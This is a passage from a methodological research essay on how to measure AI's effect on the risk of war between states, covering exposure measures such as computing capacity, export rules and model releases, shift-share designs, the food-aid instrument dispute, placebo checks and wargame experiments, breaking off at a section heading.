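None of the three shows who uses the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that many clusters can be used remotely, so a cluster's location does not show whose AI it runs. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, a measure based on location adds them to Malaysia's score. Location matters more for a study of military power than for one of economic disruption, since armed forces handling secret data would probably prefer computers at home.

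Coverage is also uneven. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database built from satellite images and permits, covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) has yearly customs data for about 200 countries from 2020 to 2023, but its chip category includes processors and controllers in general, so a country that imports chips to assemble phones or cars could look like an AI power. The dataset recorded $304 billion of chip imports in 2023 and only $35 billion of server imports.

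Because of smuggling, the records are likely to miss the most chips in states that have the worst relations with the United States, since smuggling is a response to export controls and controls are a response to rivalry. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate would be about a third of China's total. China also recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

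War can affect where companies build data centres, even though states have less control over computing capacity than over their arsenals. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of computing capacity at the end of 2025, and they choose sites largely for commercial reasons such as land and electricity. But in April 2026 Epoch AI warned that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow the building of data centres and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. If war cuts computing capacity, a study could wrongly conclude that AI makes war less likely.

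Unlike most measures, computing data can capture the expected growth in a rival's AI that might provoke a preventive war. Epoch AI's cluster data include planned sites, such as a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and a 1-gigawatt one in India, each with a rating of how likely it is. A researcher could use these plans to estimate the gap that governments expect several years ahead. But the data are weakest for China, where such estimates would matter most. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) left China out of their chart of planned clusters through 2030 because they had too little information.

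### Public use and national readiness

Anthropic and Microsoft have both published estimates of how much people in each country use AI. Customs data don't measure this, because a country with no AI chips can have millions of users. Public use is also less likely than military spending to change in response to rivalry between states. These estimates could suit a study of false information or of AI's effect on jobs.

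The main gaps in the companies' data come from their own policies. Anthropic's estimates cover use of its Claude models, which it does not offer in China or Russia, so a low score may reflect a lack of access to Claude rather than a lack of AI. Military and intelligence use may not appear at all. A company's figures can also change when it opens an office, cuts its prices or loses customers to a rival.

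Readiness indices cover more countries. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index scores about 170 economies on digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Oxford Insights, a consultancy, rates how ready governments are to use AI in public services. Rivalry between states is not the main cause of a country's score on either index, but this is because both largely measure wealth and good administration, which change slowly.

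A country's score from a single year drops out when a study adds fixed effects. An annual index leaves some variation, but part of it may come from changes in the index's method. These indices are more useful for measuring prior sensitivity, meaning how quickly a state could take advantage of a new model, than for measuring exposure.

### Releases of new models

Events that reach many states at once, such as the release of a much stronger AI model, are closer to El Niño. A release has an exact date, which companies usually choose for commercial reasons. Foreign governments seldom know the date far in advance, so they have little time to act before it.

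Like El Niño, a release is useful to a researcher only if it affects some states more than others. Releases of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, meet this condition. A state that already had access to the best models gains little, while one without access gains a lot:

gain(*i*, *t*) = max(0, open(*t*) − available(*i*, *t* − 1))

Here open(*t*) is the ability of the best open-weight model after the release, and available(*i*, *t* − 1) is the ability of the best model state *i* could use before the release. If state A could already use a model that scored 90 on some test and state B could use one that scored 50, an open model that scores 80 gives B a gain of 30 and A a gain of zero.

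The states with the most to gain from open models are often those that American companies do not serve, such as Russia and Iran. Their hostility to the United States is a confounder if it grew while open models were improving. Including friendly states that lacked access for other reasons, such as cost, would help.

Open models can reach armed forces quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model with open weights in January 2025. Grantland and colleagues report that the state-owned arms maker Norinco showed an autonomous combat vehicle running DeepSeek's technology early that year. This is weak evidence that open release made the vehicle possible, because a Chinese arms maker could probably have worked with DeepSeek anyway. Showing a vehicle at a launch event also does not prove that the army uses it. Grantland and colleagues cite a Brookings assessment that outsiders cannot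 judge the maturity of China's systems with high confidence.

A Chinese company's model release may also partly reflect competition with the United States, because the Chinese government subsidises its AI companies and has made leadership in AI a national goal. A new model may also affect the likelihood of war through several channels at once. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* notes that states have begun to use AI in their military postures, diplomacy and decision-making. A study of releases would therefore estimate their total effect without showing which channel mattered.

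### Chip export rules

Export rules are useful because they can reduce a state's access to AI, while most other measures of exposure only rise. They also have clear dates and name the countries they cover. But governments write them because of rivalry, so it is hard to separate the effect of having fewer chips from the effect of the hostility behind the rule.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. According to Grantland and colleagues, the restrictions forced Chinese defence firms to rely on older technology, and the Biden administration's chip policy signalled strategic rivalry with Beijing. If US–China disputes rose after 2022, China's reduced access to chips could explain the increase, but so could the worsening relations that led to the restrictions.

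A rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025 looked more promising. It sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners could buy chips almost freely, countries under American arms embargoes could buy none, and most others faced limits. Germany and France were in the top group, while Poland and Portugal, also NATO members, were in the middle one. Comparing allies in these two groups would have removed much of the effect of hostility toward the United States.

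The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, so it never limited anyone's access to chips. It could still help researchers check other studies. If relations with the middle group worsened after the announcement, a chip shortage caused by the rule can't be the reason. Resentment would be a likelier explanation, and researchers would then have to expect the same side effect from rules that did take effect.

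Another rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. In April 2026, Epoch AI noted that American controls generally permitted Chinese customers to use cloud computing overseas. The new rule is also a response to rivalry, and it took effect only weeks ago. But it affects host countries differently, depending on how much computing power their data centres sold to Chinese companies before the rule, so a researcher could compare them. Those figures would have to come from company records, since customs data do not show who rents a chip.

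Loopholes make all of these rules weaker instruments. If smuggled chips really make up a third of China's computing power, smuggling increased that power by half and offset part of the controls' effect. Anger at the ban would then bias an estimate of AI's effect more.

Governments can loosen export rules as well as tighten them. IFP, an American think tank, estimated that unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200 chip would shrink the American advantage, leaving the United States with between 1.2 and 6.7 times China's computing power. China would have nearly caught up at the low end of that range and would still be far behind at the high end, so knowing the date of such a change would not tell a researcher much about its size.

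Under the licensing policy for the H200, sellers have to show that exports to China will not reduce the capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. The number of chips China gets should therefore depend partly on American demand, which can change even when relations between the two countries do not. But when American demand is high, the United States is also acquiring more AI of its own. This variation could therefore help researchers study the effect of the gap in AI between the two states, though not the separate effect of either state's AI.

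### When companies or regulators cut off access

AI companies decide where to sell and for what purpose. Beraja and colleagues found that three of the 23 American companies in their trade data had published limits on sales of surveillance AI. IBM's limits depended on the buyer's type of regime, Microsoft's covered police departments and Google's covered all governments. A rule based on regime type is a poor natural experiment, because democracies and autocracies also differ in how often they fight and whom they fight.

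These limits also had little effect on access. American sales had been, if anything, more concentrated in mature democracies before Microsoft announced the first limit in 2018. A study that treated the announcement as a loss of access would therefore overstate the change.

Other limits result from military events. Claude was used in the American operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's former leader, and the Pentagon then reviewed its partnership with Anthropic, whose terms forbid violent uses. Vision of Humanity reports that Anthropic also refused a request to change its terms to allow Claude in fully autonomous weapons. If Anthropic or the Pentagon had ended the arrangement, American forces would have had less access to AI because of a dispute over how they were using it. Any later change in conflict could then reflect the operations that caused the dispute, rather than the reduced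 access to AI.

A company's decision may have clearer effects on states that depend on foreign suppliers. Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* points out that even a middle power that builds its own systems needs foreign chips, models and cloud services, and that the leading model providers are in one or two jurisdictions. One company's change of policy could therefore reduce access to AI in several states that had done nothing to provoke it. The researcher would need to know why the company made the change, because a decision about costs or privacy would be far more useful than one about security.

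Privacy concerns caused one such interruption in spring 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered restrictions on ChatGPT and the service was unavailable there for about four weeks. The decision was unrelated to Italy's relations with other states, and access both fell and recovered, which is rare for AI. But the interruption was short, people could get round it, and Italy was not close to war with anyone, so a study could not detect an effect on interstate conflict.

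Natural disasters have the same appeal and the same problem. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. An earthquake there in April 2024 stopped some production, but most of it resumed within days. A much longer interruption would affect some states more than others, and Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. A researcher could use that difference if an earthquake caused the interruption, but not if a blockade of Taiwan did, because the blockade would itself be the conflict that the study was meant to explain.

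### Comparing the candidates

| Measure | Coverage | Who decides it | Response to rivalry? | Channel it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI strategies and policies | 73 countries in a snapshot, 45 with dates | Governments | Yes | Shifting power | Records intentions, and some policies restrict AI |
| Defence AI spending and patents | Patchy | Governments and arms makers | Yes | Shifting power | Secrecy, and patents miss states that buy abroad |
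| Drone strikes | Worldwide, 2018–2025 | Armed forces | Yes, it counts acts of war | Cheaper fighting | War produces the strikes |
| Surveillance AI imports | 136 importers, 2008–2021 | Governments and companies | Mostly a response to unrest at home | Social upheaval | Purchases follow unrest |
| Computing capacity | Most detailed since 2022 | Mainly large US companies | Partly, through export controls | Shifting power | Users may be in another country |
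| Public AI use | Countries the companies serve | Users and companies | Little | False reports, social upheaval | Misses military use and unserved countries |
| Readiness indices | About 170 or more countries | Governments, slowly | Little | No single channel | Largely measures wealth |
| New model releases | Worldwide, exact dates | AI companies | Partly | Several at once | Needs a measure of who gains most |
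| Chip export rules | Countries the rules name | Mainly the US government | Yes | Shifting power | Hostility causes the rule |
| Company limits on access | Countries or uses the company names | AI companies | Often | False reports, faster decisions | Often depends on regime type or military use |
| Privacy bans and natural disasters | Very few cases | Regulators or chance | No | Depends on the service lost | Too short and too rare |

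A study should use more than one of these measures, but two measures with the same bias do not provide independent evidence. The number of AI strategies and AI spending both rise when a state feels threatened, so finding that both are linked to conflict would add little to finding it for one. Among states under export controls, rivalry increases the number of strategies but reduces recorded computing capacity. If both measures were positively associated with conflict, rivalry would not easily explain both results.

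## Building the comparison and testing it for false results

To use a measure of AI exposure, a researcher must also decide what to compare. The obvious design to copy is the El Niño study by Hsiang and colleagues, which tested whether a worldwide shock raised conflict more in the countries it affected most. An AI version would replace the temperature of the Pacific with the ability of the best AI models, and would sort pairs of states by how well placed they were to use such models before the models existed.

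### The El Niño design with AI in it

The model looks like this:

conflict(*p*, *t*) = *β* × capability(*t*) × exposure(*p*) + *μ*(*p*) + *θ*(*t*) + *ε*(*p*, *t*)

- conflict(*p*, *t*) is 1 if a conflict began between pair *p* in year *t*, and 0 otherwise.
- capability(*t*) is the test score of the best AI model available at the end of the previous year. It is the same for every pair.
- exposure(*p*) is a fixed score from before the AI boom, such as the two states' combined computing capacity in 2021. It has to predate the boom because later capacity may respond to conflict.
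- *μ*(*p*), *θ*(*t*) and *ε*(*p*, *t*) are the pair effect, the year effect and the error, as in the climate studies.

Suppose capability rises by 20 points, and one pair has an exposure of 0.9 and another 0.2. In the model, AI adds 18*β* to the first pair's risk and 4*β* to the second's. If the first pair's risk rose by 1.4 percentage points more than the second's, *β* is 0.1 percentage points of risk for each point of capability at an exposure of 1.

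The year effect absorbs any effect of AI that all pairs share. If AI made every pair of states 10 percentage points more likely to fight, this model would estimate an effect of zero. It can only show whether AI changed the likelihood of conflict more for pairs that were more exposed to it.

### Two ways to justify the design

This is a shift-share design, with AI capability as the shift and each pair's exposure as the share. *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2024) explains that the design can give a causal answer for either of two reasons, and that a researcher should say which one applies.

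**The shares are unrelated to trends in conflict.** This argument assumes that conflict would have followed parallel trends in exposed and unexposed pairs if AI had not advanced. One of the guide's examples is the sudden arrival of Cuban migrants in the United States. A researcher can compare wages in cities that already had many Cuban residents with wages in cities that had few, if the two would otherwise have moved together. A city's Cuban share is a good measure because it mainly reflects exposure to this migration. Borusyak and colleagues call such shares "tailored" and warn against "generic" ones, which also measure exposure to many other shocks.

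Computing capacity in 2021 is a generic share, because states that had a lot of it were also rich, traded heavily in electronics and cared about relations between China and the United States. If those relations worsened, these states' risk of conflict could change for reasons unrelated to what AI can do. The same objection applies to readiness indices and defence budgets.

**The shifts are as good as random, and there are many of them.** In this case, the shares can be generic. Suppose a lottery sets the subsidy for each industry. Steel regions may differ from farming regions, but the lottery favours neither, so the average subsidy that a region's industries receive is random. This works only with many draws, because with two or three, the industries with the largest subsidies could easily be in unusual regions by chance.

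The AI model above has one shift a year. Borusyak and colleagues accept that a long run of years can stand in for many industries, but the study is then equivalent to a regression on the yearly series, however many pairs of states it contains. The El Niño study had 54 years, while a study of 2023 to 2026 has four. Estimating a constant and a slope leaves two degrees of freedom, so an estimate would have to be 4.3 standard errors from zero to be significant, instead of the usual two. Including earlier decades, when the best models could do little, adds years but no new episodes of rising capability.

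A better design would use many separate shifts. Language could provide them, because new models improve more in some languages than in others. A researcher could measure each release's improvement in each language and weight it by how much a state's officials work in that language. A state's working languages usually long predate its current disputes. But the improvements might not be random, because models tend to do best in languages with a lot of text online. Another problem is that many officials can already work in English.

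Counting the languages would also overstate the evidence. Borusyak and colleagues measure the effective number of shifts as 1 divided by the sum of the squared average shares. Suppose English makes up 30% of official work across all states, French 15%, Arabic 12%, Spanish 11%, and 32 other languages 1% each. The squared shares add up to 0.142, so the 36 languages provide about as much evidence as seven languages with equal shares.

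### Why a rising line fits everything

Even with a good share, the basic AI model has a serious flaw. Suppose capability rises by the same amount, *b*, every year. Apart from a constant that the pair effect absorbs, the AI term becomes:

*β* × *b* × exposure(*p*) × *t*

This is a straight line through time that is steeper for exposed pairs, and the data contain no other information about AI. Anything else that has grown since 2022 and mattered more to rich, well-armed states, such as military spending, cheap drones or distrust between Washington and Beijing, will produce the same line. Replacing the capability score with worldwide sales of electric cars would give nearly the same result.

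The year effects do not remove such a trend. Controlling for each rival explanation would help a little, but a few years of data are not enough to separate the effects of five series that all rise together.

El Niño is much harder to confuse with a trend, because any competing cause would have to rise and fall at the same times. Hsiang and colleagues also reran their analysis on year-to-year changes and found no sign that slow trends had produced the result.

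### The dispute over food aid

Economists have argued over a study that closely resembles the model of AI's effect on conflict. Nunn and Qian (2014), in *US Food Aid and Civil Conflict*, studied whether American food aid makes wars worse, for instance because armed groups steal it. Simply comparing countries that receive more aid with those that receive less would be misleading, because the United States may send more food to countries at war, or less if deliveries become too dangerous.

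Nunn and Qian used the American wheat harvest as an instrument for American food aid. The US government used to buy wheat from farmers at a set price, so a big harvest left it with large reserves, and it shipped much of this surplus abroad the next year. A big harvest should therefore mean more aid for countries that regularly receive it and little change for the others. They multiplied the previous year's harvest by the fraction of years in which each country received any American food aid. Their data covered 125 countries from 1971 to 2006.

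Among regular recipients, an extra 10 million tonnes of wheat was associated with a 3.9 percentage point rise in the share of countries in civil conflict. Among the others, the rise was 0.8 points and not statistically significant. In the full analysis, each additional 1,000 tonnes of aid raised the chance of civil conflict by 0.25 points. For an average recipient, 10% more aid raised the risk by 0.7 points, or about 4% of its usual level.

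Nunn and Qian found that the aid prolonged civil conflicts but had little effect on whether they began and no effect on conflicts between states. They also reported suggestive evidence that the harm was confined to countries with a recent history of civil conflict. This is an amplification claim like the one about AI.

Christian and Barrett (2022), in *Spurious Regressions and Panel IV Estimation*, reanalysed the data and noticed that the wheat harvest, food aid and conflict had all risen and then fallen over the period. Nunn and Qian treat the data as 36 yearly experiments, but Christian and Barrett argue that the data may contain only one or two eras, and that big harvests happened to coincide with many civil wars in one of them.

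To show that a match between such eras proves little, they replaced the harvest with worldwide sales of music cassettes, which also rose and fell. In a version of the model without the exposure shares, cassettes were the better instrument. With cassettes, 1,000 tonnes of aid raised the estimated risk of conflict by 0.85 points (standard error 0.31), compared with 0.51 points (0.33) with wheat.

Multiplying by exposure did not solve the problem. Conflict had risen and fallen strongly among regular recipients of aid but not among the countries that received it least often, so the two groups did not follow parallel trends. Christian and Barrett then created 1,000 instruments that drifted randomly from year to year and ran each through the full model, with exposure shares and year effects. About half of the estimates should have been negative, but only 23.8% were.

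The bias is toward the reverse effect, that of conflict risk on AI purchases, which the instrument was meant to remove. Suppose AI has no effect on conflict, but states buy 2% more AI for every percentage point of extra risk they face. An instrument that is unrelated to AI but happens to rise with conflict risk will also rise with AI purchases. Dividing its association with risk by its association with AI purchases gives an estimate that each 1% increase in AI raises risk by half a percentage point, when the estimate actually reflects how states respond to risk.

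Christian and Barrett's remedy is *first differencing*, which replaces every variable with its change since the previous year. This removed the bias in their simulations. When they applied it to the real data, without the exposure shares, the estimated effect of aid turned negative and was no longer significant.

This doesn't show that food aid is harmless. Christian and Barrett say that finding one absurd variable that fits cannot invalidate an instrument, and that an effect may show up over a long period but not from one year to the next. Their reversal on the real data also comes from the simpler model, not Nunn and Qian's main one. But the food-aid result depends on the two groups of countries having had parallel trends, and the data give good reason to doubt that they did.

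The economist Sébastien Mary questioned the result on different grounds. He saw no clear reason why food aid should do more harm than good, according to the University of Kansas' *Adverse effects of humanitarian food aid disputed in new study* (2019). Critics also objected that the 2009 study's link between heat and African civil war may have reflected common trends. *Reply to Sutton et al* replied that they had misunderstood the analysis. The 2009 study had at least included a separate time trend for each country.

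Borusyak and colleagues also go through the food-aid study step by step, and several of their suggestions apply directly to AI:

- Nunn and Qian measured each country's tendency to receive aid during the years they were studying. It would be better to measure it beforehand.
- Researchers should calculate standard errors from the yearly series, because every country faced the same harvest.
- If the series moves slowly, they should use only the part of it that nobody could have predicted.

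The last suggestion, measuring how far AI progress departs from forecasts, is the most useful for AI. If a capability score climbs steadily from 50 to 60 to 70, differencing gives 10 and 10, and giving each pair of states its own trend then leaves no variation from which to estimate an effect. Surprises go up and down, as Pacific temperatures do. If experts expected the best model to gain 10 points this year and it gained 18, the surprise is +8. If they expected 18 the next year and it gained 12, the surprise is −6. Surprises also suit the theory that states attack because they expect a rival to grow stronger, since only news should change their expectations. This approach requires forecasts recorded in advance, and there would still be few large surprises.

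### The recent rise in interstate conflict

Uppsala counted 2, 4 and 8 interstate conflicts in 2023, 2024 and 2025. These counts have a correlation of 0.98 with the year, so they will correlate almost perfectly with anything that rose steadily over those three years, including AI.

Sorting the conflicts by exposure to AI seems to strengthen the case that AI makes conflict more likely. Suppose a researcher classes the United States, Britain, Israel, Russia and India as highly exposed. Six of the eight conflicts of 2025 then involved a highly exposed state, all except those between Thailand and Cambodia and between Afghanistan and Pakistan. Using the AI model, the researcher would probably find a positive effect.

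But four of those six conflicts belong to the regional war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023. Without them, the exposed group and the other group have two conflicts each. The apparent effect of AI comes mainly from one war that began for other reasons. AI may have made that war spread more easily, but the count can't show whether it did.

### When the answer depends on the scale

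Suppose that highly exposed pairs of states go from 4 conflicts per 1,000 pair-years to 8, and other pairs go from 2 to 4.

| | Before | After | Added conflicts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly exposed pairs | 4 | 8 | +4 | 2 |
| Other pairs | 2 | 4 | +2 | 2 |
| Effect credited to AI | | | +2 | None |

Suppose conflicts rise from 2 to 4 among pairs of states not exposed to AI and from 4 to 8 among exposed pairs. A linear model compares the number of added conflicts. It assumes that without AI the exposed pairs would also have gained 2, reaching 6, so the estimated effect of AI is the other 2. A model of percentage changes assumes that without AI the exposed pairs would also have doubled, reaching 8, so the estimated effect is zero. Both models use the same data and correct arithmetic, but their estimates differ because they make different assumptions about what would have happened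 without AI, which nobody observed.

The two models can also give effects of opposite sign. If the exposed pairs had gone from 4 to 7 conflicts per 1,000 pair-years while the others went from 2 to 4, the linear model would estimate that AI added 1 conflict per 1,000 pair-years. The ratio model would estimate that AI cut the risk by an eighth, because the exposed pairs' risk rose by a factor of 1.75 while the others' risk doubled.

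A worldwide shock that doubled every pair's risk and had nothing to do with AI would produce exactly the numbers in the table. In the linear model, it would appear as an effect of AI only because the exposed pairs started from a higher level, which is likely whenever rivalry drives purchases of AI. A finding of "+2" therefore cannot by itself support the claim that AI amplifies tensions.

Conflict data from before 2022 can help a researcher choose between the ratio and linear models. The ratio model is the better guide to what would have happened without AI if earlier waves of conflict raised both groups' risk by the same percentage, and the linear model is better if they added the same number of conflicts to each group. The researcher should choose the model before looking at later years.

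It is better still to compare groups that start from the same level, because then both scales agree on the direction of the effect. Testing amplification requires four groups, sorted by exposure to AI and by hostility before AI arrived. Suppose the conflicts in each, over equal numbers of pair-years, are as follows:

| Group | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm pairs, little AI | 1 | 2 | 2 |
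| Calm pairs, much AI | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Hostile pairs, little AI | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Hostile pairs, much AI | 10 | 25 | 2.5 |

AI made no difference to calm pairs and raised the risk for hostile ones by 25% (2.5 / 2 = 1.25). This would be amplification on either scale. To test for it in a regression, a researcher includes capability × hostility as well as capability × exposure, then looks at the coefficient on capability × hostility × exposure. If capability × hostility is left out, any general worsening of old rivalries will look like an effect of AI.

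Such a test needs many conflicts. With the 65 conflicts among hostile pairs in the table, the standard error of the 25% effect is more than twice the effect. Detecting it reliably would take nearly 3,000 conflicts. At 33 militarized disputes a year, collecting that many would take 90 years, even if every dispute fell into one of the hostile groups.

### A before-and-after study of lost access

An event that takes AI away avoids the problem of the rising line. Suppose a company closes its AI service in 20 countries because it is too costly to run there, while similar countries keep it. A researcher could then estimate a separate effect for each year before and after the closure:

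conflict(*p*, *t*) = Σ *β*(*k*) × affected(*p*) × [*t* is *k* years after the closure] + *μ*(*p*) + *θ*(*t*) + *ε*(*p*, *t*)

The bracket equals 1 in the year it describes and 0 otherwise, and affected(*p*) equals 1 if the pair includes one of the 20 countries. The year before the closure is the baseline. The estimates for earlier years should be close to zero, because a closure cannot affect conflicts that came before it unless governments expected it.

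Suppose both groups had 5 disputes per 1,000 pair-years before some pairs lost access to AI. Afterwards the affected pairs have 4 and the others have 6. If the affected pairs would otherwise also have had 6, losing access cut their risk by a third, which suggests that having AI had raised it by half. This inference assumes that officials stop relying on AI as easily as they started.

The researcher would also need to show that people in those countries used less AI. If they switched to a rival service and total use fell by only a third, the study would estimate only the effect of that partial drop. If the company later returned, any effect on the risk of conflict should reverse, and few other explanations would predict both changes.

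A study that uses an export rule should separately analyze pairs of states that include the rule's maker, because the rule may anger its target regardless of its effect on AI. The study should also record separate dates for the announcement and the first real shortage of chips. Chips already installed keep working, so a change in conflict a month after the announcement probably reflects the political reaction to the rule.

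The small number of conflicts again limits what the study can detect. Twenty countries belong to 3,690 of the world's country pairs. At the 1990s rate of about one militarized dispute a year for every 300 pairs, these pairs would have about 12 disputes a year, or 37 in three years. If the study compared the three years before with the three years after, and the trend in other pairs were known exactly, it could reliably detect only a fall of more than 55%.

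### Lightning and other instruments for new technology

Researchers who study the spread of technology have looked for natural events that slow it, and many have settled on lightning. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog explains that lightning damages phone masts, which makes networks more expensive to run and less reliable, so companies build fewer masts. Manacorda and Tesei, who studied mobile phones and protest in Africa, found that one standard deviation more lightning slowed the growth of coverage by about 0.25 percentage points a year, or 7% of the continent's overall growth.

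One study of mobile phones and protests includes a good placebo test, which found no link between lightning and protests before mobile phones arrived. But other studies have used lightning as an instrument for power cuts, landlines, internet use and 3G coverage. If lightning affects all of these, the estimated effect of mobile phones may actually come from unreliable electricity. Rainfall has the same problem as an instrument, so far on a larger scale.

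Gallen and Raymond (2021) argue in *Broken Instruments* that economists can collectively invalidate an instrument in this way, even if each study looks sound on its own. They collected about 960 papers that used instruments. They identified six groups of overused instruments, including weather, religion and distance to water, which together appeared in 317 papers.

Electricity could be a bad control here, as income can be in studies of heat, so controlling for the other variables may not solve the problem. Gallen and Raymond suggest running the analysis with and without such controls and treating a large change in the estimate as a warning.

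Studies of AI could use similar instruments. Cheap electricity, a cool climate and nearby undersea cables all make a country a better place for data centres, and a dispute with a neighbour doesn't change any of them. But cheap electricity also supports heavy industry, which can make weapons, and cables carry trade and intelligence as well as AI traffic. The blog post suggests using lightning only as the share, so that a study tests whether places with less lightning changed more when a new technology arrived. That is an improvement, but lightning would also have affected how places responded to every earlier electrical technology.

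These instruments also provide little evidence about the states that matter most for war. Lightning affects whether a company builds a mast in a poor, remote district, but not in a capital city, where protecting the equipment will always be profitable. Likewise, cheap electricity may determine whether a middle-income country gets a data centre, but not whether the American or Chinese armed forces have AI.

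### The checks, in order

A researcher should make the following checks in this order, because each one is harder to interpret if an earlier one has failed.

1. Register the plan. Before seeing the results, publish the definition of conflict, the exposure measure, the scale, the delay and the list of tests. The conflicts of 2023 to 2025 are already famous, so a plan written now can make an honest prediction only about later years. A researcher can still test the code on data from before 2022. The check fails if the published study uses a different threshold of deaths or measure of exposure and does not explain why.

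2. Look at earlier trends. Plot the gap in conflict between exposed and unexposed pairs for each year before the AI boom. If the gap was 1.0, 1.3, 1.6 and 1.9 before 2022 and then became 2.2 and 2.5, AI has changed nothing. Borusyak and colleagues give an example from a study of migration to American cities in the 1990s. A city's share of Mexican migrants in 1980 did not predict its wage gap between migrants and natives in 1980 or 1990, but did in 2000, as the design requires. The share of Filipino migrants predicted the gap in all three years, which suggests that those cities already differed. For conflicts between states, a flat line is weak reassurance, because a handful of conflicts can hide a large trend.

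3. Try placebo years. Move the whole AI curve back fifteen years, so that the best model of 2023 appears in 2008, and rerun the analysis on conflicts from that period. Then keep the real dates and replace AI with something irrelevant that also rose, as Christian and Barrett did with cassettes. The design fails if it finds an effect of similar size in either case.

4. Try placebo outcomes. Choose something that would respond to a competing explanation but not to AI. This is hard, because AI might influence almost any hostile act. Tariffs between the two states are an imperfect candidate. If tariffs also rose more among exposed pairs, relations were probably getting worse for other reasons, although rivalry over AI is itself one reason for tariffs.

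5. Reshuffle the exposure. Assign the states' exposure scores to each other at random, rebuild the scores for every pair, and rerun the model 1,000 times. Shuffling states instead of pairs preserves the overlap between pairs that share a state. If 300 of the 1,000 random versions give an effect at least as large as the real one, the real one is unremarkable. Passing this test does not rule out a common trend, since shuffling also breaks the link between exposure and old rivalries. Shuffling only among states with similar records of conflict is stricter. In *Revisiting the effect of food aid on conflict*, an earlier version of their paper, Christian and Barrett used a related test and reported that the food-aid design found a relationship even where there might be none.

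6. Run several specifications and show them all. Two scales, levels or yearly changes, and three ways of combining two states' exposure make 12 versions. If these were independent and AI had no effect, there would be a 46% chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level. In Christian and Barrett's simulations, irrelevant instruments passed the usual test of strength 2.2% of the time without exposure shares and 3.5% with them, but 5.4% passed in at least one version. Leave out one state at a time as well. The result has failed if it appears only on one scale, vanishes when the variables become yearly changes, or depends on the pairs that include Israel or the United States.

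7. Report the smallest detectable effect with any null result. Nunn and Qian's finding of no effect on conflict between states shows why. If their design is sound, their estimate implies that 10% more food aid would change the risk of interstate conflict by somewhere between a 12% fall and a 2% rise. That rules out the 4% rise they found for civil conflict, but not a considerable fall. For AI the range will usually be much wider, since ten years of data on wars could not reliably reveal even a doubling of their rate.

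## What experiments, simulations and expert judgement can add

Wars between states are too rare to measure AI's effect on them from the historical record, but researchers can also put officers in an invented crisis, ask language models to play national leaders, or question experts. All these methods have the same limit. AI leads to war only through a chain of steps: a government acquires a system, the system changes what someone knows or risks, that person decides differently, and a rival responds. An experiment can estimate one of these steps well because the researcher controls everything else, but using that estimate to predict the rate of real wars requires assumptions about the other steps.

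### Losing a drone instead of a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia responded with air strikes on Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested whether having a crew on board explains such differences in response.

The study randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after an invented state, Katunia, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. For four teams the aircraft was a Predator drone. For the other three it was a plane whose four crew members died. The scenario was otherwise the same.

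In Lin-Greenberg's experiment, none of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, and all three teams that lost a crew did. If three teams would have recommended strikes whether they lost a drone or a crew, chance would have put all three in the crewed group only once in 35 times. Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar scenario to 158 US officers in a survey, with five possible responses ranging from doing nothing to a limited air strike. The officers chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

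These results count against the idea that war always becomes more likely when states risk less by fighting. But the games begin after the shootdown, and drones may change how many shootdowns occur. Governments may send drones on missions where they wouldn't risk a crew, and in another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames players were more willing to attack a rival's drones than its crewed aircraft. Suppose strikes follow 30% of shootdowns of crewed aircraft and 5% of shootdowns of drones. Replacing crewed aircraft with drones would then reduce strikes only if shootdowns rose less than sixfold.

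The players were also military planners, while in a real crisis a president or prime minister usually decides. One real case fits the result. When Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody was aboard, and the United States answered with a cyberattack. The games show the effect of removing the crew but not of replacing human control with AI, because a pilot on the ground flies the Predator.

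### Robots and public support for war

Robots could also make leaders more willing to fight by making war more popular at home. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, a doctoral dissertation, combines a game-theoretic model of leaders' decision to fight with a test of Russian public opinion. It was submitted in August 2023, and RAND published it in July 2026.

In the model, major powers confront each other over a third country. Autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving a state's prospects of success, cutting the economic costs of war, or increasing the political benefits of fighting. None of these effects is certain, and each would add only marginally to the incentive for competitors of the United States to use force. In the model, the United States could counter this by using technology to improve its own prospects of success and to mobilise more cheaply, which would make its promise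 to defend the third country more credible. A model like this shows which effects follow from its assumptions, but estimating their size requires other evidence.

In the opinion test, robots made no significant difference to Russian support for a military intervention. Moral arguments had the most influence. If the political benefits of fighting come mainly from public approval, this result weakens the case for the third mechanism. But the survey could have missed a moderate effect. With 500 people in each group, for example, its margin of error would be about six percentage points either way. The answers also date from 2023 or earlier, before most of the recent growth in drone warfare. Using them to predict wars would require an assumption about how far Russia's leaders follow public opinion.

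### Officers who take advice from a machine

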